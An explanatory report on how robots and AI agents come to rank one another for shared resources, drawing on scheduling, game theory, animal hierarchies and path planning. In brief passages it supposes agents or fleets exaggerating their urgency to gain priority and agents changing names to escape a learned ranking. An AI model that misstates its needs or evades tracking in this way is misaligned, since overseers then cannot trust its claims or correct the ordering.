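# Priority orderings among interacting AI agents and robots, and what they mean for human control

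## What a priority ordering is and why agents need one

When two delivery robots meet in a corridor too narrow for them to pass, one of them has to back up. A priority ordering is a ranking that determines which one does. Engineers have long written such rankings for computers, where many programs compete for one processor, and they now write them for robots and for AI systems that share machines. Agents that learn can also develop a ranking among themselves that nobody wrote. The people in charge may then find it hard to tell which agent yields to which, and even harder to change the ranking.

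In this report, an agent is a robot or program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Agents are in a resource conflict when they need something that cannot serve them all at once, such as floor space, memory, a file or a place in a queue.

### Two robots in a corridor

Such meetings happen on real streets. *Co-op delivery robot has hilarious 'standoff' on streets* (Cutler, 2024) describes two robots in Cambridge that came face to face and stayed there for "a few minutes", according to the student who photographed them. Their owner, Starship Technologies, replied that under its procedure for crossings, the robot on the traffic island reverses or moves aside and the robot on the crossing goes ahead. Landymore's *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident* describes two more robots that stopped in front of each other in Hollywood in April 2026, beside a group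 of police officers and firefighters. One backed out after half a minute.

A deadlock is a standstill in which each agent waits for another to give way. The robots in Cambridge and Hollywood got moving again, but a perfectly matched pair might not. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) proves that when two robots head for their goals while keeping a minimum distance from each other, either both are in deadlock or neither is, because the distance rule binds them equally. Deadlocked robots stand exactly the minimum distance apart, on one straight line with their goals. Such positions take up no volume in the space of all possible positions (they have measure zero), so random nudges are one feasible way out, as *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) also notes.

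A nudge is the crudest form of symmetry breaking, which means making identical agents act differently so that one can go first. The robots in the proof have only each other to avoid, but in a corridor the walls leave no room to slip past, so the pair needs a ranking. *Multi-Robot Local Motion Planning Using Dynamic Optimization Fabrics* (2023) offers a simple one. Once the robots detect a deadlock, the one nearer its goal gets the higher rank, or the choice is random if the situation is perfectly symmetric. The lower-ranked robot gets a temporary goal in the opposite direction, while the other continues towards its own goal with a stronger attraction to it. If every robot applies the same rule and knows the others' positions and goals, they do not need to exchange messages. The researchers do not claim that the method resolves every deadlock.

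Agents can also create a conflict by acting alike. In Chicago, several Coco delivery robots clogged the sidewalk after a "deployment error" made them reroute simultaneously while leaving their station, according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

### Several agents and one queue

The same problem arises in software, where there is no physical space and there are no bystanders. An LLM agent is an agent whose choices come from a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a model plus a "harness", the code that calls the model, runs tools for it and moves it from one step to the next. Several LLM agents often send their work to the same place, and they may have no information that the others exist.

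In *HiveMind* (2026), Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues describe running 11 coding agents at once through a single account with the AI company Anthropic. Three failed partway through because of connection errors, each after using about 45,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The service had enough capacity to handle all 11 one after another. The other eight had happened to space out their requests, and the researchers judge that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures.

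They then replayed the situation with simulated agents, and 73% failed without a scheduler. The test was harsher than the original incident because the simulated service produced random errors, and an agent failed at the first one it could not recover from. Capping simultaneous requests did little by itself, and about 82% of agents still failed. Automatic retries helped most, so orderly access was only part of the solution.

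*ToolSched* (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable test on one computer with 4 GB of memory. With 75 tasks running at once and no scheduler, 11 failed. When a scheduler decided when each command ran, all 75 succeeded, in slightly less time (3,254 seconds against 3,392). Reserving each task's peak needs in advance also prevented failures, but took 6,837 seconds. People who share a computer usually notice when it is overloaded and talk to one another, but an agent in its own isolated workspace sees only that its command failed. It may retry repeatedly, which makes the overload worse.

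In software, deadlock can occur when one agent holds a file and waits for a second, while another agent holds the second and waits for the first. The textbook puzzle of the dining philosophers describes the same problem with forks instead of files. Starvation is a different failure, in which other agents repeatedly go ahead of one agent and it makes no progress. If a queue always serves urgent jobs first and urgent jobs keep arriving, a routine job can wait forever. Similarly, a robot that yields to all oncoming traffic in a corridor never gets through on a busy day. Deadlock is fairly easy to notice because nothing moves. Starvation is harder to notice because the system as a whole looks productive and only the starved agent is stuck.

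### Where the order comes from, and whether it changes

In fixed precedence, a designer or authority sets the ordering or the rule that produces it. Starship's procedure for crossings is one example, and Agyemang and colleagues' scheduler is another. The scheduler sorts jobs into four priority levels, from critical to low. Within each level, it puts the job with the smallest estimated cost first and breaks ties by time of arrival.

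Emergent precedence arises from the agents' own learning or interaction. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained groups of six simple agents that met in random pairs to play Chicken, a game in which an agent gains by pressing its claim only if the other yields. Without being told who should yield, the pairs settled into dominance relationships, stable patterns in which one agent usually presses its claim and the other gives way. Across 300 groups with the same set-up, the researchers counted 248 different rankings. They could expect a ranking to form but could not have predicted which agent would rank highest.

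Fixed precedence can still produce an order that changes over time. A designer may write a ranking that never changes, such as "the hospital's own robots always go before visitors' robots", or a rule that gives priority by turns or by need. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) combines several of these kinds of rule. Among stalled robots, the system gives priority to one that is grasping or releasing an object close to another robot, or one that is within 6 cm of its target. For the rest, it holds a draw weighted for fairness, and it counts how many times each robot has had priority. Emergent orders can also change. When Rachum and colleagues made their agents learn faster, some agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another.

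Ordering by need depends on honest information about need. The World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* (2025) raises the question of whether robots that meet should go first come, first served or give priority to critical cargo. If robots broadcast their own priority, a logistics company could program its fleet to exaggerate, and a traffic authority would need a way to check that a robot claiming to carry medicine really does.

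### Access, influence and command

A hierarchy is a lasting ranking of a group's members, and people use the word for at least three kinds of ranking that need not agree. Members can be ranked by access (who gets the corridor, the food or the processor first), by influence (whose opinion or direction prevails when the group decides), or by command (who gives orders to whom). In a team of software agents, for example, a coordinator might assign the tasks while its own jobs wait behind everyone else's in the queue, and the team might adopt a plan from another agent that has no authority.

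Research on animals gives the clearest evidence that an individual can have first access to a resource without deciding what the group does next. Papageorgiou and Farine (2020), in *Shared decision-making allows subordinates to lead when dominants monopolize resources*, studied vulturine guineafowl in Kenya, large ground-living birds with a steep pecking order. When the researchers put out concentrated patches of food, the dominant birds drove the others to the edge. The hungry birds at the edge then walked off, and the dominant birds left food behind to catch up with them. The three highest-ranked males started none of 33 departures. Across all the groups, birds that had lost their place at the food started 35 of 41. Being excluded from the food seems to have led these birds to take the lead.

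The separation also has exceptions. When food was scattered and no bird could monopolise it, higher-ranked guineafowl were more successful at starting group movements. *Compromise or choose*, a later satellite-tracking study of the species, found that sex, not dominance, determined which birds had influence. By contrast, *Disentangling influence over group speed and direction* found that dominant female meerkats had more influence than other members over both the speed and the direction of the group. Similarly, *Rebels with a cause?* treats dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it, and prestige as distinct routes to rank among people. It notes that intimidation works less well at winning influence that others grant freely.

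Written rules can determine whose instructions an AI agent follows. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, assigns a level of authority to each instruction its models receive. The levels in its *Model Spec* (2025) run from root rules, which nobody can override, through system, developer and user instructions, down to guidelines. Tool outputs and the model's own earlier messages carry no authority by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives two examples. A hard safety rule overrides a user's request for help with a bomb, and a user's request for a mocking "roast" generally overrides the lower-ranked default against abuse.

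Authority over an agent is separate from priority for computing time. OpenAI's order of command ranks users below developers, but *AgentRM* (2026), a design for managing LLM agents, puts user-facing messages in the fastest of three queues, ahead of both the work agents create for one another and background maintenance.

Evidence for one kind of hierarchy is therefore weak evidence for the others. If LLM agents in a discussion tend to adopt one member's answer, they have a ranking of influence, but they may not let that member use a scarce tool first. Likewise, an agent that always gets the tool first may have no power to direct the others. The rankings may well affect each other, as they did among the guineafowl, but researchers have to measure the link, and its direction can be unexpected.

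### What counts as fair

People who call an ordering fair may mean that agents get equal shares over time, that access follows need, or only that no agent waits forever. These demands can conflict. An agent that gets one turn in a thousand does not wait forever, but its share is far from equal.

Whether agents get equal shares depends on the period over which one measures them. Suppose two agents each need a whole machine for 100 seconds. If they split it evenly at every moment, both finish after 200 seconds. If one goes first, it finishes after 100 seconds and the other still finishes after 200, so the average finishing time drops from 200 seconds to 150. *Justitia* (2025) distinguishes fairness at each instant from fairness in finishing times. The usual test of fairness in finishing times divides the time an agent takes to finish on a system shared by *N* users by the time it would need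 alone on a system one *N*th the size. In the example the ratio is 0.5 for the first agent and 1 for the second, so neither does worse than it would with a private half of the machine.

Treating every request or every token equally does not ensure equal treatment of agents, as *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) points out. An agent may make dozens of model calls, each of which has to wait for the one before, so the delays add up.

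For access by need someone has to put a number on need. In *SAGA* (2026), a scheduling system for agents on shared processors, customer *i* has a set of unfinished tasks $\mathcal{T}_i$ and a priority score of

$$AFS_i = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_i} \frac{\text{work remaining}(t)}{\text{deadline}(t) - \text{time now}}$$

A task with 60 seconds of processing left adds 0.1 to the score when its deadline is ten minutes away and 1 when it is one minute away. A patient customer's score therefore rises as its deadlines approach, which gives some protection against starvation. As written, the formula turns negative once a deadline has passed, so a system that used it would need a separate rule for late jobs. A customer could also raise its score by inventing early deadlines, just as a robot could gain priority by exaggerating the urgency of its cargo.

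AgentRM has a blunter safeguard against starvation: the scheduler periodically promotes long-running tasks to a higher queue, whatever their original rank.

### What oversight requires

Oversight is people's ability to see, correct and stop what agents are doing. For a priority ordering, this means people can find out which agent goes first, change the order, and halt an agent that misuses its place or keeps taking more than its share.

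Fixed precedence can make all of this fairly easy. In Agyemang and colleagues' system, every request passes through one program, where a person can watch the traffic and set priorities. Each agent also gets a warning when it has used 85% of its token budget, and at 100% the system saves the agent's work and stops it. The agents don't need to cooperate or even know they are being managed. Zou and colleagues point out that an LLM agent usually can't tell a delayed command from a slow one, so a scheduler can delay the agent's commands without changing how the agent does its task.

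When precedence emerges from agents' interactions, there may be no written list of who goes first. In the groups Rachum and colleagues studied, each agent's neural network held only its own part of the ranking, and the researchers reconstructed the whole from a record of which agents had pressed and which had yielded. A person who wanted a different order could not simply edit a settings file.

People also need a place in the order. In the shared workspace described above, a robot with priority stops avoiding other robots but still avoids humans. The World Economic Forum article argues that a blanket rule that robots always give way to people is inadequate. It gives the example of an automated wheelchair, which would have to yield even though it carries a passenger.

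### What proofs, experiments and observation can settle

A proof shows what must follow from its assumptions. For example, if two robots obey the same symmetric distance rule, one cannot be in deadlock without the other, wherever they start. This result is certain for robots that meet the assumptions, but it may not hold for a robot with a faulty sensor.

In an experiment, Rachum and colleagues added random errors to the signal that identified each agent's opponent. The more errors they added, the weaker the dominance relationships became. Because they varied only that signal, they could conclude that recognising the opponent helps to produce the ranking. The agents were small networks that all learned by the same method and chose between two moves, so LLM agents working together in an office may behave differently.

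Observation shows what happens in use, where nobody controls the conditions. The student's photograph shows two robots standing face to face in a Cambridge street, but it doesn't show whether they were following Starship's procedure or how many other pairs had passed each other that week without trouble.

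## Game theory: why agents settle into ranks

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others do, such as conflicts over a resource. It explains how ranks can form even among identical agents that nobody has ranked. These ranks concern access to the resource, not influence or command over other agents.

### Two equal agents and the cost of a clash

The standard model is Chicken, which Rachum and colleagues had their learning agents play. Each agent presses or yields without knowing the other's choice, and receives the payoff below (A's is listed first).

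| | B yields | B presses |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| **A presses** | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

In a narrow corridor, a payoff of 5 could stand for getting through on time, −2 for the delay of backing up, and −10 for a jam that holds up both robots.

A should yield if it expects B to press, because −2 is better than −10, and press if it expects B to yield, because 5 is better than 0. The game therefore has two outcomes in which neither agent could do better by changing only its own move. Either A presses and B yields, or B presses and A yields. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium. Identical agents with no history have no way to choose between the two, since any reasoning that leads A to press leads B to press too.

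The only equilibrium in which both behave alike is a random one. Suppose each agent presses with probability $p$. An agent has no reason to prefer either move when pressing and yielding earn the same on average:

$$-10p + 5(1-p) = -2p$$

This gives $p = 5/13$, or about 38%. Both agents press in $(5/13)^2$ of their meetings, about 15%, and each agent's average payoff is $-2 \times 5/13$, or about −0.77 per meeting. Both would do better if they always yielded and got 0, but this is unstable because either could get 5 by pressing instead.

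An agreed order removes the clashes. If A always goes first, A gets 5 and B gets −2 at every meeting. If they take turns, each averages 1.5. The total is 3 per meeting either way, so with these payoffs turn-taking is fairer than a fixed order but no more efficient.

Under the fixed order, B does worse than it would under random play (−2 against −0.77). Yet B can't improve its position by resisting alone, because it scores −10 whenever it presses against an agent that always presses. Pressing would benefit B only if A pressed in fewer than 5/13 of their meetings. B could also hold out in the hope that A eventually gives way. B loses 8 more points in each round it resists and would gain 7 more per round if the order reversed, so a ten-round fight leaves B better off only if the new order then lasts at least 12 rounds. Neither agent has a clear reason to give in first, because A faces the same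 trade-off and would save 8 points now by yielding but lose 7 in every later round.

Turn-taking is stable too, since the agent whose turn it is to yield still prefers −2 to −10. But both agents must keep track of whose turn it is, and people can take a long time to start taking turns. In an experiment by Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues, reported in *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns*, pairs of people chose repeatedly between a fast road and a side road. If they chose different roads, the one on the fast road gained 300 points and the other lost 100. If both took the fast road they got nothing, and if both took the side road each lost 200. In a representative session of 300 rounds, the pair began alternating regularly only after about 220 rounds.

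Unlike in Chicken, the fast road is the better choice in a single round of this game, whatever the other person does. Helbing and colleagues conjecture that players in either game tend to alternate when their combined payoff from making different choices is higher than their combined payoff from the better of the two matching choices. The Chicken payoffs meet that condition, since 5 − 2 is more than 0.

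### Conventions and shared signals

Agents can avoid random play if they can see a difference between them, even one that doesn't matter in itself. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, worked this out for animals. They looked for evolutionarily stable strategies, which no rare alternative can outperform once a whole population follows them. When an injury would hurt an animal more than the prize would help it, and the opponents see no difference between them, the stable strategy is to escalate at random. Once they can tell who arrived first, the stable strategies are instead "escalate if you were first, retreat if you were second" and the exact reverse.

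Under the Chicken payoffs, an agent does better by following the order of arrival than by ignoring it. If every agent presses when it arrived first and yields when it arrived second, and each is first half the time, they average 1.5. An agent among them that ignored the order and pressed 5/13 of the time would average about −1.58, because it would keep colliding with agents that had arrived before it.

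Most real differences between contestants matter at least a little, because one contestant is stronger or has more to gain. Under the common-sense convention, that contestant persists and the other retreats. Maynard Smith and Parker show that a "paradoxical" convention, in which the contestant with less to gain persists, can also be stable once everyone follows it. They argue that a population that initially ignored the difference would evolve towards the common-sense convention. Still, a convention's survival is weak evidence that it gives the resource to whoever needs it most.

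Conventions also depend on good information and on a large enough penalty for breaking them. Maynard Smith and Parker expect escalated fights when contestants have imperfect information about the difference between them. For example, two robots whose clocks disagree might each record itself as the first to arrive, and neither would yield. In *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, Parker and Rubenstein conclude that either convention is stable only if fighting does enough damage. If each agent lost only 1 point in a clash in the Chicken table, instead of 10, B would rather clash than yield, and A would no longer have priority.

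A convention based on arrival order spreads the advantage around, because the order changes from one meeting to the next and each agent is sometimes first. A serial number stays the same, so if the agent with the lower number always presses, the same member of each pair loses every time, and the convention is a ranking. Maynard Smith and Parker mostly assume that an individual can be in either role, but they note that animals might use a physical trait such as skin colour, which would usually put the same animals in the favoured role.

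Identical agents can also coordinate if they share an outside signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, called correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A device picks a combination of moves at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and shows each agent only its own move. The scheme is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by disobeying when the others obey.

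A coin toss that sends A first on heads and B first on tails passes this test. An agent assigned to yield knows the other will press, so it loses 2 points by yielding and would lose 10 by pressing. An agent assigned to press knows the other will yield, so it gains 5 points by pressing and would get 0 by yielding. With a fair coin, each agent averages 1.5 points.

The coin can also be biased. An agent that goes first in a share $q$ of meetings averages $7q - 2$ points, which beats the −0.77 of random play whenever $q$ is above 16/91, or about 18%. A lopsided priority scheme can therefore leave both agents better off than having no scheme, but a strict ranking does not, because the lower agent never goes first and averages −2.

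### Why a line is unlikely by chance

Pairwise relationships don't necessarily produce a ranking of the whole group. Agent A may prevail over B, B over C, and C over A. If all three want the same charging point, each must yield to one of the others, so the relationships alone don't determine who charges first.

Such cycles should be common if chance decides each relationship. Six agents form 15 pairs, and each pair can go either way, so there are $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ possible patterns. Only $6! = 720$ of them, about 2%, form a perfect line, in which each agent prevails over all those below it. The chance of a line is 75% among three agents and about one in ten million among ten.

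Hens do far better than chance. Landau (1951), in *On Dominance Relations and the Structure of Animal Societies*, notes that a flock of ten to twenty normally has no more than two or three cycles. To measure how close a group of $n$ members comes to a line, he counted the number $v_j$ of others that each member $j$ dominates and defined

$$h = \frac{12}{n^3-n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(v_j-\frac{n-1}{2}\right)^2$$

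The index $h$ is 1 for a perfect line and 0 when every member dominates equally many others. In one flock of ten, the top three hens dominated eight others each and the rest dominated 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which gives $h$ = 0.975. If coin tosses decided which hen in each pair dominated, $h$ would average $3/(n+1)$ for a flock of $n$, or 0.27 for a flock of ten.

Landau found that differences in ability between hens bring the index $h$ close to 1 only if very small differences are almost decisive. He assumed that each bird's ability comes from a bell curve and that the abler of two birds is more likely, though not certain, to dominate. In 200 staged fights between hens, the best predictor of success was comb size, with a correlation of 0.593. A trait with that correlation gives an index of only about 0.34 in a very large flock, and by his formula about 0.52 in a flock of ten. If several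 independent traits matter, the expected index is lower still. *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure* explains that many members of a group have close to average fighting ability, so none of them reliably beats the others, and cycles are likely.

Landau concluded that social factors, such as the history of earlier wins, must account for much of the order. His argument applies where ability only loosely predicts who wins. When the slightest difference in ability decides every contest, his formulas give a perfectly linear ranking. Software can meet that condition. If one agent's requests always reach a server a millisecond before another's, the faster agent wins every time, and a group of such agents will form a linear ranking without any social factors.

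### How winning leads to more winning

Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg (1996), in *Mathematical Model of Self-Organizing Hierarchies in Animal Societies*, built a model of how earlier wins shape later ones, drawing on their experiments with paper wasps. Each individual $i$ has a number $F_i$, its "force", which starts at 0. When $i$ fights $j$, it wins with probability

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta(F_i-F_j)}}$$

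where $\eta$ sets how strongly a difference in force affects the result. In the simplest version, the winner's force then rises by 1 and the loser's falls by 1. All forces also drift back towards 0 at a rate $\mu$, as the effects of past fights fade.

With $\eta = 1$, both individuals have an even chance of winning the first fight. The winner's force is then 1 and the loser's is −1, so the winner would have an 88% chance of winning an immediate rematch. If it won again, its chance in a third fight would be 98%. Both individuals also carry their new force into fights with others, so luck in the early fights decides who ends up at the top. Because one number describes each individual, the group tends to sort itself along a single scale, which makes cycles less likely.

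Whether ranks form at all depends on whether individuals fight often enough to outpace forgetting. Suppose one individual has a small lead $F$ over the rest of a large group. Its chance of winning is then about $1/2 + \eta F/4$, so a fight adds about $\eta F/2$ to its force on average, while forgetting removes about $\mu F$ in each time step. If $\rho$ is the chance of a fight in a given step, the lead grows when

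$$\rho > \frac{2\mu}{\eta}$$

In Bonabeau and colleagues' calculations with $\eta = 2$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the group stayed equal when the density $\rho$ was 0.09 and split into ranks when it was 0.11. If learning agents behave similarly, an operator who puts more of them on the same server could create a ranking without changing any agent's program.

Physicists have disagreed about how sharp this threshold is. Stauffer, in *Phase transition in hierarchy model of Bonabeau et al*, reports that he and a colleague found the original threshold was an artefact of simulations that had not reached a steady state. He recovered a threshold by changing a rule. Lacasa and Luque, in *Bonabeau hierarchy models revisited*, then derived one mathematically for the original model. They also showed that in Stauffer's version an equal group stays equal at every density, and ranks appear only if the group starts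 out unequal enough. Malarz, Stauffer and Kułakowski, in *Bonabeau model on a fully connected graph*, found a threshold even when individuals had no positions and anyone could meet anyone. *A piecewise linear model of self-organized hierarchy formation* (2020) still calls understanding of the original model limited. The exact threshold is therefore a poor guide to how many agents a real system can hold before ranks appear.

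The evidence from animals is mixed. If luck matters as much as the model implies, a group that separates and meets again should often form a different order. Bonabeau and colleagues cite an experiment on cockroaches in which only about half of the hierarchies re-formed as before. But the model doesn't fully explain how their wasps behaved after the researchers removed the top wasp. Fights became much more frequent, and the new top wasp accounted for 45% of all acts of dominance. *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies* tests explanations that start from individuals, including winner-loser models, against animal pecking orders and finds them fragile.

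### How labels turn into lasting inequality

In Bonabeau's model an individual's rank comes from its own record, but a visible label can produce inequality between whole groups, even if the label means nothing. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) simulated agents that meet in random pairs to divide a pie. Each agent demands 30, 50 or 70% of it. If the two demands total 100% or less, both agents get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. Each agent remembers its most recent opponents' demands and usually makes the demand that would have earned it the most against them, but occasionally it chooses at random.

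When the agents all looked alike, the population usually ended up in one of two states, neither of which had a lasting upper class. In one, nearly everyone asked for half. In the other, agents kept switching between asking for 30 and asking for 70, often clashed or left part of the pie unclaimed, and averaged about a quarter of the pie each.

The researchers then marked half of the agents "dark" and half "light". The two groups had the same abilities and followed the same rule, but each agent now kept separate memories of dark and light opponents. In one run with 100 agents and a memory of 20 meetings, a class system formed within 225 periods. Agents split the pie equally within their own group, but when the groups met, dark agents took 70 and light agents 30.

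Suppose that by chance a light agent has met nine dark opponents who demanded 70 and eleven who demanded 50. If it asks for 50, it can expect 27.5, so it does better to ask for 30, which it is sure to get. A dark agent that remembers 15 light opponents asking for 30 and five asking for 50 can expect 52.5 from demanding 70, but only 50 from demanding half. Each agent responds sensibly to its own experience, and its choice gives the other side more reason to keep behaving as it does.

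In a harsher run, the dark agents shared equally among themselves and dominated the light agents, who also fought one another.

Axtell and colleagues show that, over a long enough period, the population spends most of its time at or near equal shares if memories are long, the population is large relative to memory length and random choices are rare. But even without labels, ten agents with a memory of 13 meetings needed more than 100,000 periods on average to get from the quarrelsome state to equal sharing, and the wait grew exponentially with both memory and population. Escapes from the class system were so rare that the researchers didn't try to measure them systematically. Poza (2011), in *New Insights on the Emergence of Classes Model*, replicated the model in detail and studied the effect of possible biases in it.

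The philosopher Cailin O'Connor uses models of this kind in her book *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019) to explain inequality between social groups. She argues that categories such as gender help two people coordinate when they need to do different things, because they can use a visible label to settle who does what. The same labels allow unfair bargaining conventions to take hold, even if nobody is prejudiced and the groups are equally able. She also describes how a minority can lose out because of its size alone. Its members meet the majority much more often than the majority meets them, so they adapt faster, and when early demands are high, they learn to accept less.

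In these models, a discriminatory norm can arise without prejudice, though the models don't show how much real inequality arose this way. AI agents on a shared platform may also carry labels, such as the name of the company that made them. An agent that learns from past dealings and keeps its records by company could help create the same kind of norm.

### Repeated meetings, recognisable partners and stable payoffs

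All of these explanations of lasting ranks rely on repeated meetings. Ranks based on force fade if fights are rare, and agents in the bargaining model act on what they remember of past encounters. A software agent that starts up for one task and then shuts down has no such memory unless its operator saves a record between runs. Repeated meetings also let rivals in price-fixing games keep prices high, since each can punish the other later.

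An agent can yield to a particular partner only if it recognises that partner, or at least sees a label or role. The agents in Rachum and colleagues' experiment had to recognise their partners. If software agents can change their names, one that has learned to yield could return under a new name and meet opponents that have no history with it. Bonabeau's basic model does not require recognition, because each individual's history is stored in its own force, which affects its fights with every opponent.

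The payoffs also have to stay roughly the same. Suppose the lower-ranked agent in the Chicken game has a deadline, so that it now loses 12 points by waiting instead of 2. It will press whatever the other agent does, because it loses only 10 even in a clash. The higher-ranked agent will press too, because it has learned to expect no resistance. An order can also break down if clashes start to do little harm. When a server automatically retries every failed request, an agent may lose very little in a collision, so the lower-ranked agent no longer has much reason to wait.

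## Scheduling and route planning: what designed priority rules guarantee

A designer can set the priority order in advance instead of waiting for ranks to emerge. Researchers can then sometimes prove what a rule will do before any robot moves, but the proofs depend on conditions about the shape of the map and how the robots move.

### Planning one robot at a time

Route planners for robots usually treat the floor as a network of cells. At each time step, a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. Two robots may not share a cell or pass through each other by swapping cells. Planning for all the robots together soon becomes impractical because the number of possible arrangements grows so fast. Ryan (2011), in *Exploiting Subgraph Structure in Multi-Robot Path Planning*, calculates that three robots on a map of only 18 cells can stand in 4,896 different arrangements.

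Prioritised planning makes the problem much smaller. The planner ranks the robots and finds the best route for the first as if it were alone. It then takes the other robots in order and finds each one the best route that avoids the robots whose routes are already set. It never changes an earlier route.

This saves a lot of computing, but the planner can miss solutions. Ryan describes two robots that need to trade places in a corridor four cells long, with a side bay next to the third cell. Robot A is in the first cell, at the closed end, and robot B is in the second. If A plans first, its best route is a single step into the second cell, where it stays and blocks B. If B plans first, it steps into the first cell, and A has no way out except through B. The robots can swap if B backs into the side bay, A drives past to the fourth cell, B goes to the first cell and A returns to the second. Prioritised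 planning misses this solution because it requires each robot to make a detour for the other, and the top robot never makes one.

Such failures become common in crowded spaces. On random maps with 30 locations, Ryan's prioritised planner solved every problem with up to three robots but failed on 26% of those with nine and 46% of those with ten. Ryan cut the failures to 3 in 1,000 by dividing each map into corridors, rings and open areas and planning the exact movements inside them later.

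A designer may not have chosen a ranking that works, even when one exists. *Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Ma, Harabor and colleagues, 2018) proves that no fixed order solves every problem that some order can solve. One of its examples has three robots and a map where two parking cells on the left open onto a junction. From the junction, an upper cell and a lower cell both lead to an exit on the right.

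- Robot 1 starts in one parking cell and needs to reach the exit.
- Robot 2 starts in the lower cell and needs to reach the junction.
- Robot 3 starts in the other parking cell and needs to reach the upper cell.

Only the order 1, 3, 2 works. Robot 2 will stop at the junction permanently, so any robot that plans after it may be unable to leave its parking cell. If robot 3 plans before robot 1, robot 3 ends up in the upper cell, and robot 1 has to go through the lower one, where robot 2 can't get out of its way. Any order a designer fixes in advance will fail for some numbering of these robots.

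Even the right order can fail, because robot 1 has two equally short routes to the exit, and if the planner picks the lower one, robot 2 is trapped again.

A ranking can also produce a plan that works but is slower than necessary. In another of Ma and colleagues' examples, the fastest plan sends robot 1 ahead of robot 2 at one crossing and behind it at a later one. The robots' travel times in that plan total 48 steps, and no fixed ranking can bring the total below 49.

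Designers can avoid outright failure by providing enough parking space. If every robot can wait at its start and at its goal without blocking others, any order works, because each robot can stay where it is until all the higher-ranked ones have arrived. This takes up floor space, and the lowest-ranked robot may wait a very long time. Alternatively, the planner can search for a good order. Ma and colleagues' Priority-Based Search starts with no ranking and ranks one robot above another only when their routes collide. It planned routes for 600 robots in less than a minute on maps with enough parking space. But it can't solve a problem like Ryan's swap, for which no order works.

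### Priority inversion and the Mars Pathfinder resets

A ranking can also break down while a system is running. Computer programs often protect shared data with a lock, which only one task can hold at a time. Suppose a computer always runs the highest-ranked task that is ready. A low-ranked task needs the lock for 3 milliseconds, and a high-ranked task needs the same lock for 4. A medium-ranked task has 20 milliseconds of work and doesn't need the lock.

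| Time (ms) | Fixed ranks only | With priority inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low takes the lock | Low takes the lock |
| 1 | High needs the lock and waits; Low resumes | High needs the lock and waits; Low resumes at High's rank |
| 2 | Medium interrupts Low | Medium has to wait |
| 3 | Medium is still running | Low releases the lock; High runs |
| 7 | Medium is still running | High finishes; Medium runs |
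| 22 | Medium finishes; Low resumes | Medium is still running |
| 23 | Low releases the lock; High runs | Medium is still running |
| 27 | High finishes | Medium finishes |

With fixed ranks, the high-ranked task waits 22 milliseconds, mostly for a medium-ranked task that doesn't need the lock. This delay is called priority inversion, and it has no limit if more medium-ranked tasks keep arriving.

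NASA's Mars Pathfinder spacecraft had a priority inversion problem after it landed in July 1997. A low-ranked task that handled weather data held a lock that a high-ranked task needed to distribute data around the spacecraft. Medium-ranked tasks interrupted the weather task, so the high-ranked task didn't finish on time. Another task detected the missed deadline and reset the computer, which postponed the rest of the day's planned work. Engineers reproduced the fault on Earth and then sent the spacecraft a change that switched on priority inheritance for the lock, an option the operating system already had.

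Under priority inheritance, while a task holds a lock, it takes the rank of the highest-ranked task waiting for that lock. In the table, this cuts the high-ranked task's wait from 22 milliseconds to 2, but the medium-ranked task finishes 5 milliseconds later. The high-ranked task still has to wait for the low-ranked one to release the lock, so programmers need to make sure tasks hold locks only briefly. Inheritance also doesn't prevent deadlock. If two tasks each hold a lock that the other needs, raising their ranks doesn't free either lock.

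### Robots that borrow priority

The same inversion can happen on a warehouse floor, with cells in place of locks. A low-ranked robot stands in the way of a high-ranked one, and the only cell it could move into belongs to a medium-ranked robot. Okumura, Machida and colleagues (2019), in *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding*, adapted the repair from computing. Their method, PIBT for short, plans one time step at a time:

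1. Every robot that hasn't reached its goal adds 1 to its priority. A robot at its goal drops back to its starting value, a number between 0 and 1 that is different for each robot and so prevents ties.
2. The highest-ranked robot claims the neighbouring cell that is nearest its goal.
3. If a robot that hasn't yet chosen a move is in that cell, it borrows the rank of the robot it is blocking and chooses next. It may push another robot in the same way, but it can't trade places with the robot that pushed it.
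4. If a robot has nowhere to go, it signals failure to the robot that pushed it, which then tries its next-best cell. This is the backtracking. If the chain of pushes reaches an empty cell, the robots along it all move together.
5. The highest-ranked robot still without a move goes next, until every robot has one.

In one of the researchers' examples, robot 7 pushes robot 6, which pushes 5, which pushes 4, which pushes 3. Robot 3 has no free cell to enter, so the failure passes back to robot 4, which has no alternative, and then to robot 5, which pushes robot 1 instead. Robot 1 pushes robot 2 into an empty cell, and robots 7, 6, 5, 1 and 2 all move.

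Okumura and colleagues prove that every robot will reach its goal if each pair of neighbouring cells lies on a loop of at least three cells. On such a map, the top-ranked robot can always take the step it has chosen. Even if robots fill the whole loop, they can all shift one place around it, with the last one entering the cell that the top robot is leaving. The top robot therefore follows a shortest route to its goal. When it arrives, its priority drops and another robot that has been waiting becomes top-ranked.

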